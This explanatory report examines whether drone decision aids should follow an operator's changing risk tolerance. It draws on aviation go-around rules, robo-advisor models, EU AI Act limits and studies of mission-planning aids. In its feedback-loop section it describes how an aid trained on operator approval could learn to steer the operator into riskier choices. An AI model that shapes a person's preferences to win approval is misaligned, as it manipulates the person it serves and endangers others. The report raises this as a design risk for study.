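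The aid had no detectable effect on how quickly commanders made their first decision after an interruption. It also appears to have been unobtrusive, since 88% of participants said they did not notice the warnings. Without a measure of how much risk commanders accepted, the higher scores cannot show whether the aid made anyone bolder or more cautious.

Gaze could still help an aid interpret a risky choice. If a drone operator flies on without looking at the 15% crash estimate, the choice is only weak evidence that the operator accepts a 15% risk. But gaze cannot show whether the operator understood or believed the number.

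### Asking the operator

Direct questions can separate explanations that the operator's choices leave mixed together. Consider again the two operators who were equally likely to fly on at a displayed risk of 15%. The aid could ask each of them:

- What do you think the chance of a crash is on this pass?
- At what chance of a crash would you turn back?

Suppose one operator estimates the risk at 5% and would accept up to 10%. The aid should explain why its own estimate is higher. If another operator estimates the risk at 15% and would accept up to 20%, the aid should ask whether the search has become more valuable. If it has not, the higher threshold may reflect a change in risk tolerance.

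People can give short ratings during demanding work. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (2021), 14 participants rated their workload with Instantaneous Self Assessment, a quick scale designed for use during a task. Their ratings rose as the task became harder. Hamann and colleagues used the same scale but collected spoken ratings after each five-minute block, just before a break, so their study offers little evidence about how distracting a question would be in flight.

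The drone commander experiment gives a rough idea of how long an interruption could delay an operator. After an interruption, commanders typically took 4 to 5 seconds to make a simple decision and 7 to 11 seconds to make a complex one. The interruptions were planning and map-reading tasks, so a single question should cause less delay. But a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 35 metres in seven seconds, which matters close to rock. It would be safer to ask before the pass, while the drone is hovering in open air.

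A setting on the display would interrupt the operator less. The operator could choose a 10% threshold before take-off and change it during the mission, which would make the aid adaptable. However, a busy or tired operator may forget to update the setting. The aid could therefore show the current threshold beside each recommendation and ask a question only when the operator's choice conflicts with it, for example if the operator flies on at 15% with the threshold set to 10%.

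Answers to direct questions would not always be accurate. *The Role of Psychological and Physiological Factors in Decision Making under Risk* (2016) cites studies in which different measures of a person's attitude to risk gave conflicting results, and the same measure sometimes gave different results over time. An operator who has just decided to fly on may name a high threshold to justify the decision, or repeat the authorised risk limit if a supervisor will see the answer.

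An aid can account for unreliable answers with the same kind of calculation it uses for choices. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the operator's threshold has risen from 10% to 20%. If operators answer "20%" four times in five when their threshold has risen and one time in five when it hasn't changed, hearing that answer would raise the probability to 31%. If a faster heartbeat were only twice as likely after a rise as without one, detecting it would raise the probability to 18%. These rates are invented, and researchers would need to measure the actual rates during real or simulated missions before a designer could rely on either the answers or heart rate.

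### European limits on monitoring workers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory text excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" from emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A sensor that only detects fatigue for this purpose therefore falls outside the ban, but data protection law still applies to the recordings.

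An aid that inferred fear or excitement from an operator's heart rate or facial expressions, and then adjusted its estimate of risk tolerance, would be closer to what the EU AI Act prohibits. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the Act's safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and does not allow employers to monitor workers' stress in general. A civilian rescue service would have a stronger case for such a system if a crash could injure someone than if it could only destroy the drone.

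The Act does not list risk tolerance as an emotion, so it is less clear whether the ban covers a system that infers risk tolerance without inferring an emotion. The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heartbeat, so it would not cover an aid that used only an operator's typed answer or chosen threshold. The ban also would not apply to an aid built only for military drone crews, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

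## Whether the aid should follow a change in risk tolerance

Suppose a drone operator would have turned back at a 10% chance of a crash this morning but will now accept 20%, and the aid has good evidence of this change. The last pass carries a 15% risk, so the advice depends on which threshold the aid uses. The aid could follow the change and recommend the pass, keep the 10% threshold agreed before take-off and recommend going home, or point out the change and ask the operator about it. Researchers do not seem to have compared these policies on an aid that adapts to risk tolerance, so the case for each rests on argument and on inference from investing, airline flying and other fields.

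### The argument for following

The argument for following a change in risk tolerance is that the aid exists to serve the operator's aims, and the operator's current choices are the best evidence of those aims. For a similar reason, Davis and colleagues made ADDAM keep updating its estimates of an operator's values.

The claim that the aid exists to serve its user's aims fits robo-advisors, programs that manage investments for clients, well. The client owns the money, and as Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) note in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, U.S. law requires a robo-advisor to act in the client's best interest. In the drone case, however, the rescue service owns the drone, the walker depends on the search, and a crash could injure someone below. If the operator's aims depart from the service's, an aid that follows them puts the operator's aims ahead of other people's interests.

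Davis and colleagues thought adaptive aids would be most useful in organisations that set goals as general guidelines and give individuals some autonomy. They also suggested comparing an operator's estimated values with the organisation's standards, which would make little sense if the operator's values always took priority.

Someone who thinks the aid should follow the operator's risk tolerance could argue that the service chose the operator for their judgement, and that operators will ignore an aid that keeps contradicting them. Davis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's acceptance of a decision aid depended on whether they agreed with its logic or had a choice in it. This finding supports involving the operator, but not necessarily following every change in their risk tolerance, because an operator can also agree with the logic of a fixed limit, especially one they helped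 to set.

People also change their choices without changing their aims, which weakens the claim that current choices are the best evidence of those aims. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. People were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

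A pass at 15% is a similarly hard choice for an operator whose threshold is close to 15%, so some reversals won't reflect a change in risk tolerance. The kidney choices were hypothetical, and the percentages would not apply to a drone mission. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should adopt changes caused by reflection and ignore those caused by tiredness or inattention. They also conclude that methods based only on people's choices are poor at revealing how and why preferences change.

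Noise in the operator's choices is only a reason for the aid to wait for more of them before following a change. The aid should take a changed choice seriously because the operator may have information the aid lacks. Suppose the operator learns by radio that another team heard a whistle from the gorge. An aid that held its threshold at 10% would recommend abandoning the strip where the walker probably is.

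Following the change would give the right advice for that strip but could give the wrong advice afterwards. The whistle makes the gorge more valuable to search, but not the hillside beyond it. An aid that recorded the change as greater risk tolerance would then recommend passes over the hillside at risks of up to 20%, when the threshold there should still be 10%. To avoid this, the aid needs information about the whistle, which the operator's choices do not provide.

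### Earlier and current preferences

Even if the operator's attitude to risk has really changed, the aid must still choose whether to follow the earlier attitude or the current one. Personalised AI assistants usually make this choice by default. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer and make no allowance for later changes in the user.

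*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this choice formally. It extends a standard model of sequential decisions by making the reward for each action in each situation also depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state can change on its own or because of what the AI system does. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every state the person could be in. In one of its examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some.

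The last pass at the gorge is ambiguous in the same way. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, a pass with a 15% chance of loss is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 compared with going home. An operator with a 20% threshold might instead value the gain at 2 and the loss at 8, which makes the same pass worth 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8 = +0.5.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when preferences change. The table applies six of them to an operator whose threshold has risen from 10% to 20%.

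| Objective | Preferences that count | Advice at a 15% risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the operator had at the start | Go home | Blocks legitimate changes of mind |
| Real-time reward | Those the operator has at each moment | Make the pass | Can reward the aid for changing the operator |
| Final reward | Those the operator has at the end | Make the pass, if the threshold stays at 20% | Gives the aid even more reason to change the operator |
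| Natural shifts | Those the operator would have had without the aid | Make the pass, if the threshold would have risen anyway | Treats unaided changes as good enough |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set, such as the organisation's | Go home, if the organisation's threshold is 10% | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and the aid acts only if none would prefer it to do nothing | No recommendation | Often leaves the aid with nothing to do |

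The other two objectives are meant to limit the aid's influence. Under one, the aid must not alter how the person's preferences develop, and under the other, it considers only the current step. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples, in which the preferences were known, prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real operators.

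Under ParetoUD, the drone's aid would recommend an option only if operators with either risk threshold would choose it. At an 8% risk, both would fly, so the aid can recommend the pass. At 25%, both would turn back, so it can recommend going home. Between 10% and 20%, they would choose differently, so the aid would give its risk estimate without recommending either option. The aid therefore has to account for the change in risk tolerance only in that range.

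Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story behind an example can change which preferences seem to deserve priority, even if the mathematics stays the same. So whether the aid should follow a rise in risk tolerance from 10% to 20% depends partly on what caused the rise.

### Four causes of the same change

In all four cases below, the operator's threshold has risen from 10% to 20% and the next pass carries a 15% risk. An aid with the ask policy keeps the 10% threshold until it has an answer.

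| Why the threshold rose | Follow | Hold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander has raised the value of finding the walker | Good advice | Bad advice, which conflicts with the commander's priorities | Good advice after an unnecessary delay |
| The operator has heard news that the aid lacks | Good advice now, possibly bad advice later | Bad advice | Good advice, and the aid can record the news |
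| The operator is exhausted | Bad advice | Good advice | Unreliable, because a tired person answers |
| The operator wants to make up for losing a drone earlier | Bad advice | Good advice | Depends on the question |

When the commander raises the value of the search, someone can enter the new value, so the aid should not have to infer anything. The threshold formula then gives 20%, but a pass above the authorised risk limit would still need approval.

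The whistle report best shows why the aid should ask, "What has changed?" The question is quick, and the aid learns from the answer which strip has become more valuable. A supervisor can also check the answer with the team that reported the whistle.

The exhaustion case assumes that tiredness has made the operator bolder, although it makes some people more cautious. Keeping the earlier threshold works here because the operator had no reason to change it and would probably prefer it after a night's sleep. Tiredness can also make the operator fly worse. If it raises the chance of a crash from 15% to 22%, the operator should go home even with a 20% threshold, so the aid may also need to update its risk estimate.

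Exhausted operators are poor judges of their own exhaustion, so the aid should ask someone else. Beroggi and Wallace (2000), in *Multi-Expert Operational Risk Management*, designed a system for several experts who jointly assess a sudden hazard, such as a snowstorm on a route for dangerous goods. If one expert's assessment is too far from the group's, the system can disregard it or, if there is time, ask the expert to reassess. Beroggi and Wallace treat experts as consistent if they keep the same rank within the group, even if they always give the lowest risk. A drone aid could similarly seek a second opinion when an operator has moved from accepting a 10% risk to accepting 20%, but not when the operator has always accepted 20%.

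The operator who wants to make up for a lost drone is the hardest case, because wanting to recover a loss is a real preference. If the operator owned both drones, the aid might reasonably leave the decision to them. But this operator would be risking the service's second drone to feel better about losing the first. Losing the first drone may even be a reason for more caution. If the service has only one left, losing it might count as a loss of 14 units instead of 9, which would lower the threshold from 10% to 1/15, or about 7%. The aid could display the question "Would you make this pass if the first drone had returned?" If the operator answers no, they have a good reason to turn back.

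In practice the aid will often be unable to identify the cause of the change. Suppose there is an even chance that the search has become more valuable, with a gain of 2.25 instead of 1, and an even chance that nothing relevant has changed. The pass is then worth 0.56 more than going home in the first case and 0.5 less in the second. If the operator takes the aid's advice, following the change gains 0.03 on average and holding to the earlier tolerance gains nothing. Asking a question that always revealed the cause would gain 0.28, because the operator would fly only when the search was worth it. The aid should therefore ask unless the delay reduces the mission's value by more than 0.25, a quarter of the value of an ordinary completed search. If the operator's answer is wrong one time in five, asking still justifies a loss of up to 0.14 from the delay.

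When there is no time to ask the operator, keeping the original risk tolerance is probably safer than following the change, because the operator can more easily correct the aid's mistake. An operator who has heard the whistle knows why the advice to go home is wrong and can ignore it, but an exhausted operator has nothing to warn them that the aid is wrong to recommend the pass.

### Who may accept the risk

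Under U.S. Army doctrine, the authority to accept risk stays with the commander even if an operator becomes more tolerant of it. *Enhance Decision Making*, in The Griffon, explains that planners first reduce the danger with precautions, and the commander then decides whether to accept the residual risk.

The Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer organisation that flies search-and-rescue missions in the United States, applies the same principle to small drones. According to the CAP Drone Wiki's *What is Flight Release*, a score on a risk matrix determines who can approve a flight:

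| Risk score | Who can approve the flight |
|---|---|
| 14–27 (low) | The briefing officer, or the remote pilot |
| 28–37 (moderate) | A more senior member of the incident staff |
| 38–49 (high) | The incident commander, or a senior officer of the wing |

A pilot can approve their own flight at a risk score of 26 but not at 30, however comfortable they feel. The US Army's *Flight Regulations* (2006), since replaced, set out three steps: acceptance of the mission, a briefing by an experienced pilot to clarify it and reduce its risks, and approval by the chain of command.

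These rules would allow an aid to follow an operator's risk tolerance up to the authorised limit. If that limit is 12%, the aid could follow an operator whose threshold moves from 8% to 11%, because the commander has already accepted that much risk. If the threshold moves to 15%, the aid should refer the decision to someone who can raise the limit, and who would have to be reachable during the flight. The US Air Force has revised its instruction to treat risk management as continuous and to give detailed guidance on applying it during operations, so a limit set before take-off need not be final.

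Airline captains have more freedom. *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, covers aircraft that are too fast, too high or otherwise badly set up as they come in to land. The normal response is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The captain can still land if that is safer, but the decision should rest on "a specific, identifiable hazard", such as a fault in the aircraft or another aircraft in the wrong place. Schedule pressure and a lack of confidence in flying a go-around do not count, and busy airspace is not normally enough on its own.

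A drone aid could apply a similar test to an operator's answer. The whistle from the gorge is specific and someone else can check it, whereas "I want to get this one done" gives no information about the search or the danger. The aviation test covers only whether a go-around is more dangerous. A rescue service also has to consider what it gains by continuing, so its test would need to be wider.

### Limits agreed in advance

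The rules on unstable approaches are also the best-documented example of a limit agreed beforehand. An airline specifies the correct flight path, speed, engine power and rate of descent, and the height by which the aircraft must meet these criteria. *Regulatory guidance for stabilised approach criteria*, published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), gives the example of 1,000 feet above the airfield in instrument conditions and 500 feet in visual conditions. A crew that does not meet the criteria should go around. The airline has already decided, in calmer circumstances, how much risk is acceptable, so the captain does not have to judge this seconds from the runway.

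Pilots rarely comply with the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reported in *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) that about 96% of approaches are stable, and that only about 3% of the unstable ones end in a go-around. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 12 of them. In *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the aviation news publisher AIN puts the share of go-arounds at 3% to 5%, based on U.S. government data. The Civil Aviation Authority reported in August 2026 that crews were continuing a rising number of unstable approaches to landing.

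Most continued unstable approaches end without incident, but Civil Aviation Authority data for 2024 and 2025 indicate that they are 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard or long landing or a tail strike. That figure does not measure how much safer a go-around would have been, because these aircraft were already in difficulty and a go-around also has risks.

The reasons for continuing seem to vary. According to slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, some airline managers considered their own policies unrealistic and the definition of a stable approach too narrow. If they are right, some pilots who continue are making a sensible exception. But FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that crews who continued scored lower than crews who went around on all nine measures of situational awareness, and discussed possible threats much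 less. This suggests that many crews continue because they overlook the danger, not because they have weighed it and accepted it. Pilots also told researchers that they faced no consequences for breaking the rule, according to an article by the Flight Safety Foundation.

An aid that followed pilots' choices would learn to recommend landing from almost every unstable approach. An aid that kept the limit fixed would recommend a go-around each time, and most crews would ignore it if they kept behaving as they do now. The same article gives some evidence for pointing out the problem. Compared with pilots who had continued, four times as many of those who had gone around said that a colleague on the flight deck typically prompted go-arounds. This doesn't prove that the prompts caused the go-arounds, since crews who speak up may be more careful in other ways. A prompt from software may also influence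 pilots less than one from a colleague.

For the drone, an agreed limit would need instructions for applying it. Before take-off, the operator and commander could agree on a 10% threshold, where to check it (hovering in open air before the gorge), what to do if the risk is higher (go home), and which kinds of news would justify an exception. The aid could then refer to the operator's own plan when it pointed out a change.

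### When to ask

Asking more often gives the aid more recent information, but the answers may reflect the operator's mood. Capponi and colleagues modelled this problem for a robo-advisor that regularly asks clients about their risk aversion, or reluctance to take risks. In the model, clients exaggerate their risk aversion after the market has done badly and understate it after the market has done well:

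reported risk aversion = actual risk aversion × exp(−βx)

Here x is the average amount per period by which the market has beaten expectations since the last question, and β (beta) is how strongly this affects the client. If β is 4 and the market has beaten expectations by 2 percentage points a month, the client reports a risk aversion about 8% too low. Longer gaps between questions reduce this bias because good and bad months partly cancel out, but real changes in risk aversion, such as those caused by a new job, then go undetected for longer.

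Capponi and colleagues prove that an approximate version of their model has a single best interval between questions whenever clients have both kinds of change. With their illustrative values, which include a β of 4 and a 5% chance each month of a real change, their formula gives an average error in the program's estimate of risk tolerance of about 18% if it asks every month or once a year, and about 12% if it asks every four months. Some companies already restrict changes. For example, Wealthfront, a robo-advising firm, allowed clients to change their risk score only once a month.

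These intervals have no direct equivalent in a mission that lasts a few hours, but Capponi and colleagues expect the bias to be worse if clients contact the program after extreme returns, when they are most elated or discouraged. A drone aid that asks about a threshold just after a crash or a narrow escape would have the same problem. It could still ask factual questions at that moment, such as whether there is news about the walker, and leave any change to the agreed threshold until a planned pause, such as a battery swap.

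Capponi and colleagues also simulated a client who keeps 60% of their money in shares and cuts this by almost a third in recessions. Over ten years this client earned 74% on average, compared with 88% for a client who kept the proportion fixed. This result depends on the assumption that shares offer a better return for their risk in recessions. Losing a drone does not make the last pass more worth its risk, so the result does not support keeping the aid's setting fixed in that case.

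How the aid asks about risk tolerance also matters. Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, argue that stating risk aversion as a single number requires a full understanding of what the number means and may provoke an emotional response. Their robo-advisor instead suggests an investment, and the client scores it and indicates whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The robo-advisor then adjusts its suggestion and repeats the process until the client is satisfied. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the client's preferences, the robo-advisor can identify the client's current risk aversion after enough rounds, even if the scores contain errors.

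An aid could use this format by recommending that the operator go home and asking whether the advice seems too cautious. The operator would probably find this question easier to answer than one about percentages. But a program that stops when the client is satisfied follows the client's current preference by design. An operator determined to make up for a lost drone would keep calling the advice too cautious until the aid recommended the pass.

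### The feedback loop

An aid that follows an operator's choices can also influence them, as Davis and colleagues recognised in 1975. In their pilot study, advice seemed to exaggerate the differences between students who did not know the program was adapting to them, but each group had only three students, so this could easily be chance. ADDAM could also adapt within five rounds, although its designers thought four or five outcomes were usually too few to justify a change of tactics.

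The loop could raise the risk. Suppose, for example, that the aid sets its threshold to the highest risk the operator has recently accepted, and that the operator finds the aid's approval reassuring enough to go 2 percentage points above the threshold. Starting from a threshold of 10%, the operator flies a pass at 12% risk, the aid raises its threshold to 12%, and the operator then flies a pass at 14%. By the fifth pass, the operator has accepted a 20% risk. If the threshold had stayed at 10%, the operator would never have gone above 12%.

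There is a 42% chance that all five passes end without a crash, and the operator could easily take that outcome as proof that the advice was sound. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that airline crews can make the same mistake by treating an uneventful landing from an unstable approach as evidence that the safety margin was acceptable.

This escalation depends on the operator repeatedly going a little further than the aid recommends, and adaptation alone would not produce it. If the operator were at 20% and the aid at 10%, and each moved halfway towards the other, they would meet at 15% and stay there. That could still be harmful if the operator's boldness came from exhaustion, because without the aid's influence the operator might have returned to 10% after rest.

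Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk to AI assistants that had been assigned opinions. Participants found assistants that shared their own opinions more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. If this also applies to advice about risk, an aid would become more persuasive as it moved closer to the operator's view, even when that view was mistaken. Nobody seems to have measured whether operators respond to an adaptive aid in this way.

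The loop could be stronger if designers trained the aid to maximise the operator's approval over a whole mission. Suppose a search needs three passes at a 15% risk, each with a different drone, and flying the first would raise the operator's threshold from 10% to 20%. Under the real-time objective, the first pass counts as −0.5 and the next two as +0.5 each. The total of +0.5 is better than going home, so training would reward the aid for talking the operator into the first pass. Under the final-reward objective, even one pass would count as a success because the operator would approve of it afterwards. ADDAM had no such incentive because it only corrected its predictions and did not plan to change the operator.

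High approval ratings would not show whether an aid is following an operator's risk tolerance or changing it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that shapes what they want. Designers could instead compare the risks that operators accept with and without the aid.

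An aid could also weaken the loop by letting each exception expire. If an operator with the authority to make a pass at 15% gives a good reason for it, the aid can recommend that pass and then return to the agreed 10%. The operator would need a new reason to exceed 10% on the next strip.

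## Changing what the aid recommends

When an operator has only two options, such as making the last pass or going home, an aid can adapt to a change in risk tolerance by raising or lowering its risk threshold. Many missions offer more options. An operator with three drones and a dozen possible targets needs a ranking, and the designer has to decide how a bolder or more cautious attitude should change it. Engineers have proposed several settings for reordering the ranking, but they have rarely tested one on operators whose risk tolerance changed during a mission.

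### The risk setting in SCOUT

SCOUT (Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed) is a simulator that the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory built to study how one person manages three search drones. Each target has a point value and a deadline. If a drone has time to search only half of the target's area, it has a 50% chance of finding the target, and the operator gets either all the points or none. The risk is that a search will fail and waste time, not that the drone will crash.

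In 2016 SCOUT's designers proposed ranking targets by a "perceived value" that depends on the operator's attitude to risk:

perceived value = V × min(TD / (TS × R), 1)

V is the target's value in points, TD is the search time available before the deadline, and TS is the time a full search would take. The "min" takes the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets, so a target never counts for more than its full value. A higher R means more caution. The designers call R a risk threshold, but it is not a probability of loss.

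At R = 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. At R = 0.5, it gives a target full value if the drone can search half the area. At R = 1.5, it gives full value only if the drone has time to search the whole area one and a half times. The table applies these settings to three targets.

| Target | V | TD/TS | Perceived value at R = 0.5 | At R = 1 | At R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 600 | 360 (best) | 240 |
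| B | 900 | 0.35 | 630 (best) | 315 | 210 |
| C | 300 | 1.6 | 300 | 300 | 300 (best) |

The aid would send a risk-neutral operator to A, a bold one to B and a cautious one to C.

However, the formula handles caution badly. When R is above 1, it divides the value of every target with a TD/TS of 1 or less by the same number, so the order of those targets never changes. Target A scores 360 and target B scores 315 at R = 1. At R = 10 they score 36 and 31.5, so A still ranks higher although it is much more likely to be found. Target C ranks first at R = 1.5 only because it has time to spare.

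The problem appears in the designers' own example of a cautious operator, who prefers a certain 200 points to a 50% chance of 500. If the drone has exactly enough time to search the whole area of the 200-point target, the formula gives the certain target 200/R and the gamble 250/R, so the gamble scores higher however cautious the setting. The certain target can score higher only if R is above 1.25 and the drone has at least 25% more time than it needs.

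Bold settings cause a different problem. At R = 0.5, a 600-point target scores 600 whether its chance of success is 50% or 100%, but even a very bold operator would prefer the 100% chance.

A designer could avoid both problems by raising the chance of success to the power R:

value = V × p^R, where p = min(TD/TS, 1).

At R = 2, the certain 200 points keep their full value and the gamble falls to 125, so the cautious operator gets the right advice. The three targets in the table score 216, 110 and 300 at R = 2, and 465, 532 and 300 at R = 0.5, so C still wins at the cautious setting and B at the bold one. When the operator is choosing between single targets, this version ranks them exactly as expected utility would. R = 2 matches an operator whose utility is the square root of the points, and R = 0.5 matches one whose utility is the square.

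SCOUT's designers also suggested inferring an operator's attitude to risk from their plan. The program would score the operator's plan and the best risk-neutral plan at several values of R. If the operator's plan scores higher at a cautious setting, the program would class the operator as cautious, and if it scores higher at a bold setting, as bold. If it never scores higher, the operator may have made a poor plan.

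Suppose an operator chooses C from the three targets. At R = 1.5, C beats the risk-neutral choice, A, by 300 to 240, so the program would infer caution. But A is the best choice for any R between about 0.53 and 1.2, so an operator could become noticeably bolder or more cautious within that range and still choose A. If an operator takes the certain 200 points with no time to spare, the program would wrongly treat this cautious plan as a mistake, because it doesn't outscore the gamble at any setting.

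The designers expected to refine the formula and planned to build it into a route-planning tool. Their earlier experiments in SCOUT measured workload and attention in 20 volunteers. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether operators make better decisions when they can change R, or of whether the program can detect a change in their risk tolerance.

### Risk settings on other drone systems

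Some drone software already lets the operator set a level of risk. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (2015) describes a simulator called RESCHU, in which hazardous areas appear and disappear while one person supervises several vehicles. The operator selects a low, medium or high damage tolerance and presses a button, and the software calculates new routes. The operator can do this during the mission, but has to notice that their tolerance has changed and decide which of the three levels fits it.

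*Extending QGroundControl for Automated Mission Planning of UAVs* (2024) describes a more detailed profile for a drone control program. The operator sets two heights above the ground. The lower height counts as 100% risk, and anything above the higher counts as 0%. The operator sets similar values for fuel, the distance between drones and time out of radio coverage, then rates the importance of each risk from very low to very high.

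An operator who feels bolder could easily change the wrong part of this profile. Suppose the heights, which determine the estimated risk, are 10 and 30 metres. If the operator lowers the second to 20 metres, the program will treat a flight at 25 metres as free of risk, although the ground is no farther away. Lowering the importance of ground clearance would reflect the operator's greater tolerance for risk without changing the estimate. The percentages are also not crash probabilities, so an aid could not compare them directly with a 10% risk threshold.

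Choosing numbers can be difficult, so in *Integrating operators’ preferences into decisions of unmanned aerial vehicles*, Khannoussi, Olteanu and colleagues instead ask the operator to compare pairs of possible actions before the mission. Their program infers from the answers what the operator considers good, fair and insufficient on criteria such as risk, remaining energy and mission progress. During the flight, it selects the action that falls short on the fewest important criteria and uses the "good" levels to break ties.

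Khannoussi and colleagues give an example with three equally important criteria:

| Action | Risk | Energy left | Mission progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Low | 80% | 20% |
| Y | High | 55% | 90% |
| Z | Medium | 20% | 50% |

The operator rates a result as insufficient if it leaves less than 35% of the energy or achieves less than 40% of the mission, but rates even a high risk as fair. The program recommends Y because it is the only action with no insufficient result. If the operator becomes more cautious and starts to rate a high risk as insufficient, each action has one insufficient result. The tie-break then favours X, which is good on both risk and energy, while Y is good only on progress. The program can explain this change in a sentence. But it learns the operator's preferences before take-off, so it would keep recommending Y unless someone updated them.

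*Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) describes an interface that lets people choose a robot's route by mixing three colours that stand for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". As they change the mix, a map highlights the available route that fits it best, so they can see how a more cautious choice would change the route. A study with 24 people found that this kind of interface let users express a trade-off without an unacceptable workload. The researchers gave participants the aim of each mission, so the study did not test whether people could express their own risk tolerance.

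A relative setting such as the palette cannot replace a risk threshold, because it scores each route only against the others on offer. The safest route scores 1 and the least safe scores 0, so the safest scores 1 even if every route passes dangerously close to an obstacle. An aid that used such a palette would need a separate rule for when to recommend none of the routes.

### Changing priorities during a mission

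Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested the effect of letting operators change an aid's priorities during a mission. Thirty people, mostly students, each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, in a search for ten hidden targets. The planning aid proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify.

The planner could pursue five goals: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people used a planner with fixed priorities, another ten could select one goal at a time, and the last ten could select any combination. For the last two groups, a selected goal had a weight of 1 in the planner's calculations. An unselected goal had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of zero.

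Each operator completed two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement, which set the priorities and governed when operators could use force, stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. The changing rules at first required operators to search for new targets and destroy none, and by the end required them to destroy every hostile target.

| Result | Fixed priorities | One goal at a time | Any combination |
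|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing rules | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Share of all targets found by the end, changing rules | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Operators who destroyed a target when the rules forbade it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Changes of goal per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Share of time spent busy, changing rules | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Operator's rating of own performance out of 5, changing rules | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

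People who could select only one goal found more targets in the first five minutes, when the rules gave them one main priority, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the mission. Across both missions, the three groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the number of targets they found or how long they tracked them. Workload was also similar.

The early gain is uncertain. Clare ran about 36 statistical tests, enough to produce one or two positive results by chance, and the gain is not statistically significant after the thesis corrects for this. Two other differences remain significant. Operators who could combine goals rated their performance and confidence higher than those with fixed priorities did, and operators limited to one goal changed it more often. Those who could combine goals therefore felt they were doing better but did not perform measurably better,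 although with only ten operators per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues suggest in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that constantly switching between single goals made errors more likely and led to the three violations. This is hard to confirm with so few violations. If three of the thirty people had broken the rule at random, all three would have been in the same group about 9% of the time.

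The group with fixed priorities had the opposite problem. Their planner kept proposing strikes that the rules forbade, and all ten operators had to cancel at least one. Cancelling relabelled the target as unknown, and many operators did not correctly change it back once the rules allowed strikes. An aid can avoid both problems by treating a prohibition as a limit that no choice of priorities can override. The planner would then leave strikes out of its schedules until the rules allowed them. A rescue drone's aid could treat the authorised risk limit in the same way.

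None of Clare's five goals was about risk, so the results apply to risk tolerance only by inference. Clare and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which risk was one of five factors that people could weigh when planning drone missions. The instructions encouraged the six participants to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the mission time. By those two measures, the version that did not let people change the weights produced the best plans.

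The adjustable version may not have made the participants' decisions worse. They said afterwards that they had decided for themselves how much risk to tolerate, and a person who accepts a longer route to avoid danger will score badly on a measure that counts only time and targets. Researchers testing an aid that follows risk tolerance will have the same difficulty. They would need to score each decision by both the organisation's values and the values the operator held when making it.

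### Adaptive and adaptable aids

Clare's planner was adaptable. An adaptive version would save the operator effort but take a decision away from them. *Comparison brain based adaptive system and manual adaptable system invoking automation* reports one experiment on each approach. In the first, participants' brain signals switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control. In the second, participants did the switching themselves. They reported more workload and performed worse on a resource-management task than those in the first, though other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

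*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) compared the approaches directly and found that no approach was best on every measure. In the experiment, 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot that adjusted its speed to how close the person was (adaptive), changed speed when the person pressed a button (adaptable), or kept a constant speed. People worked fastest with the adaptive robot and felt more absorbed in the task. With the adaptable robot, they felt more autonomy but also reported higher demands. The sample was small, and slowing down when someone comes close is much simpler than inferring how much risk that person will accept.

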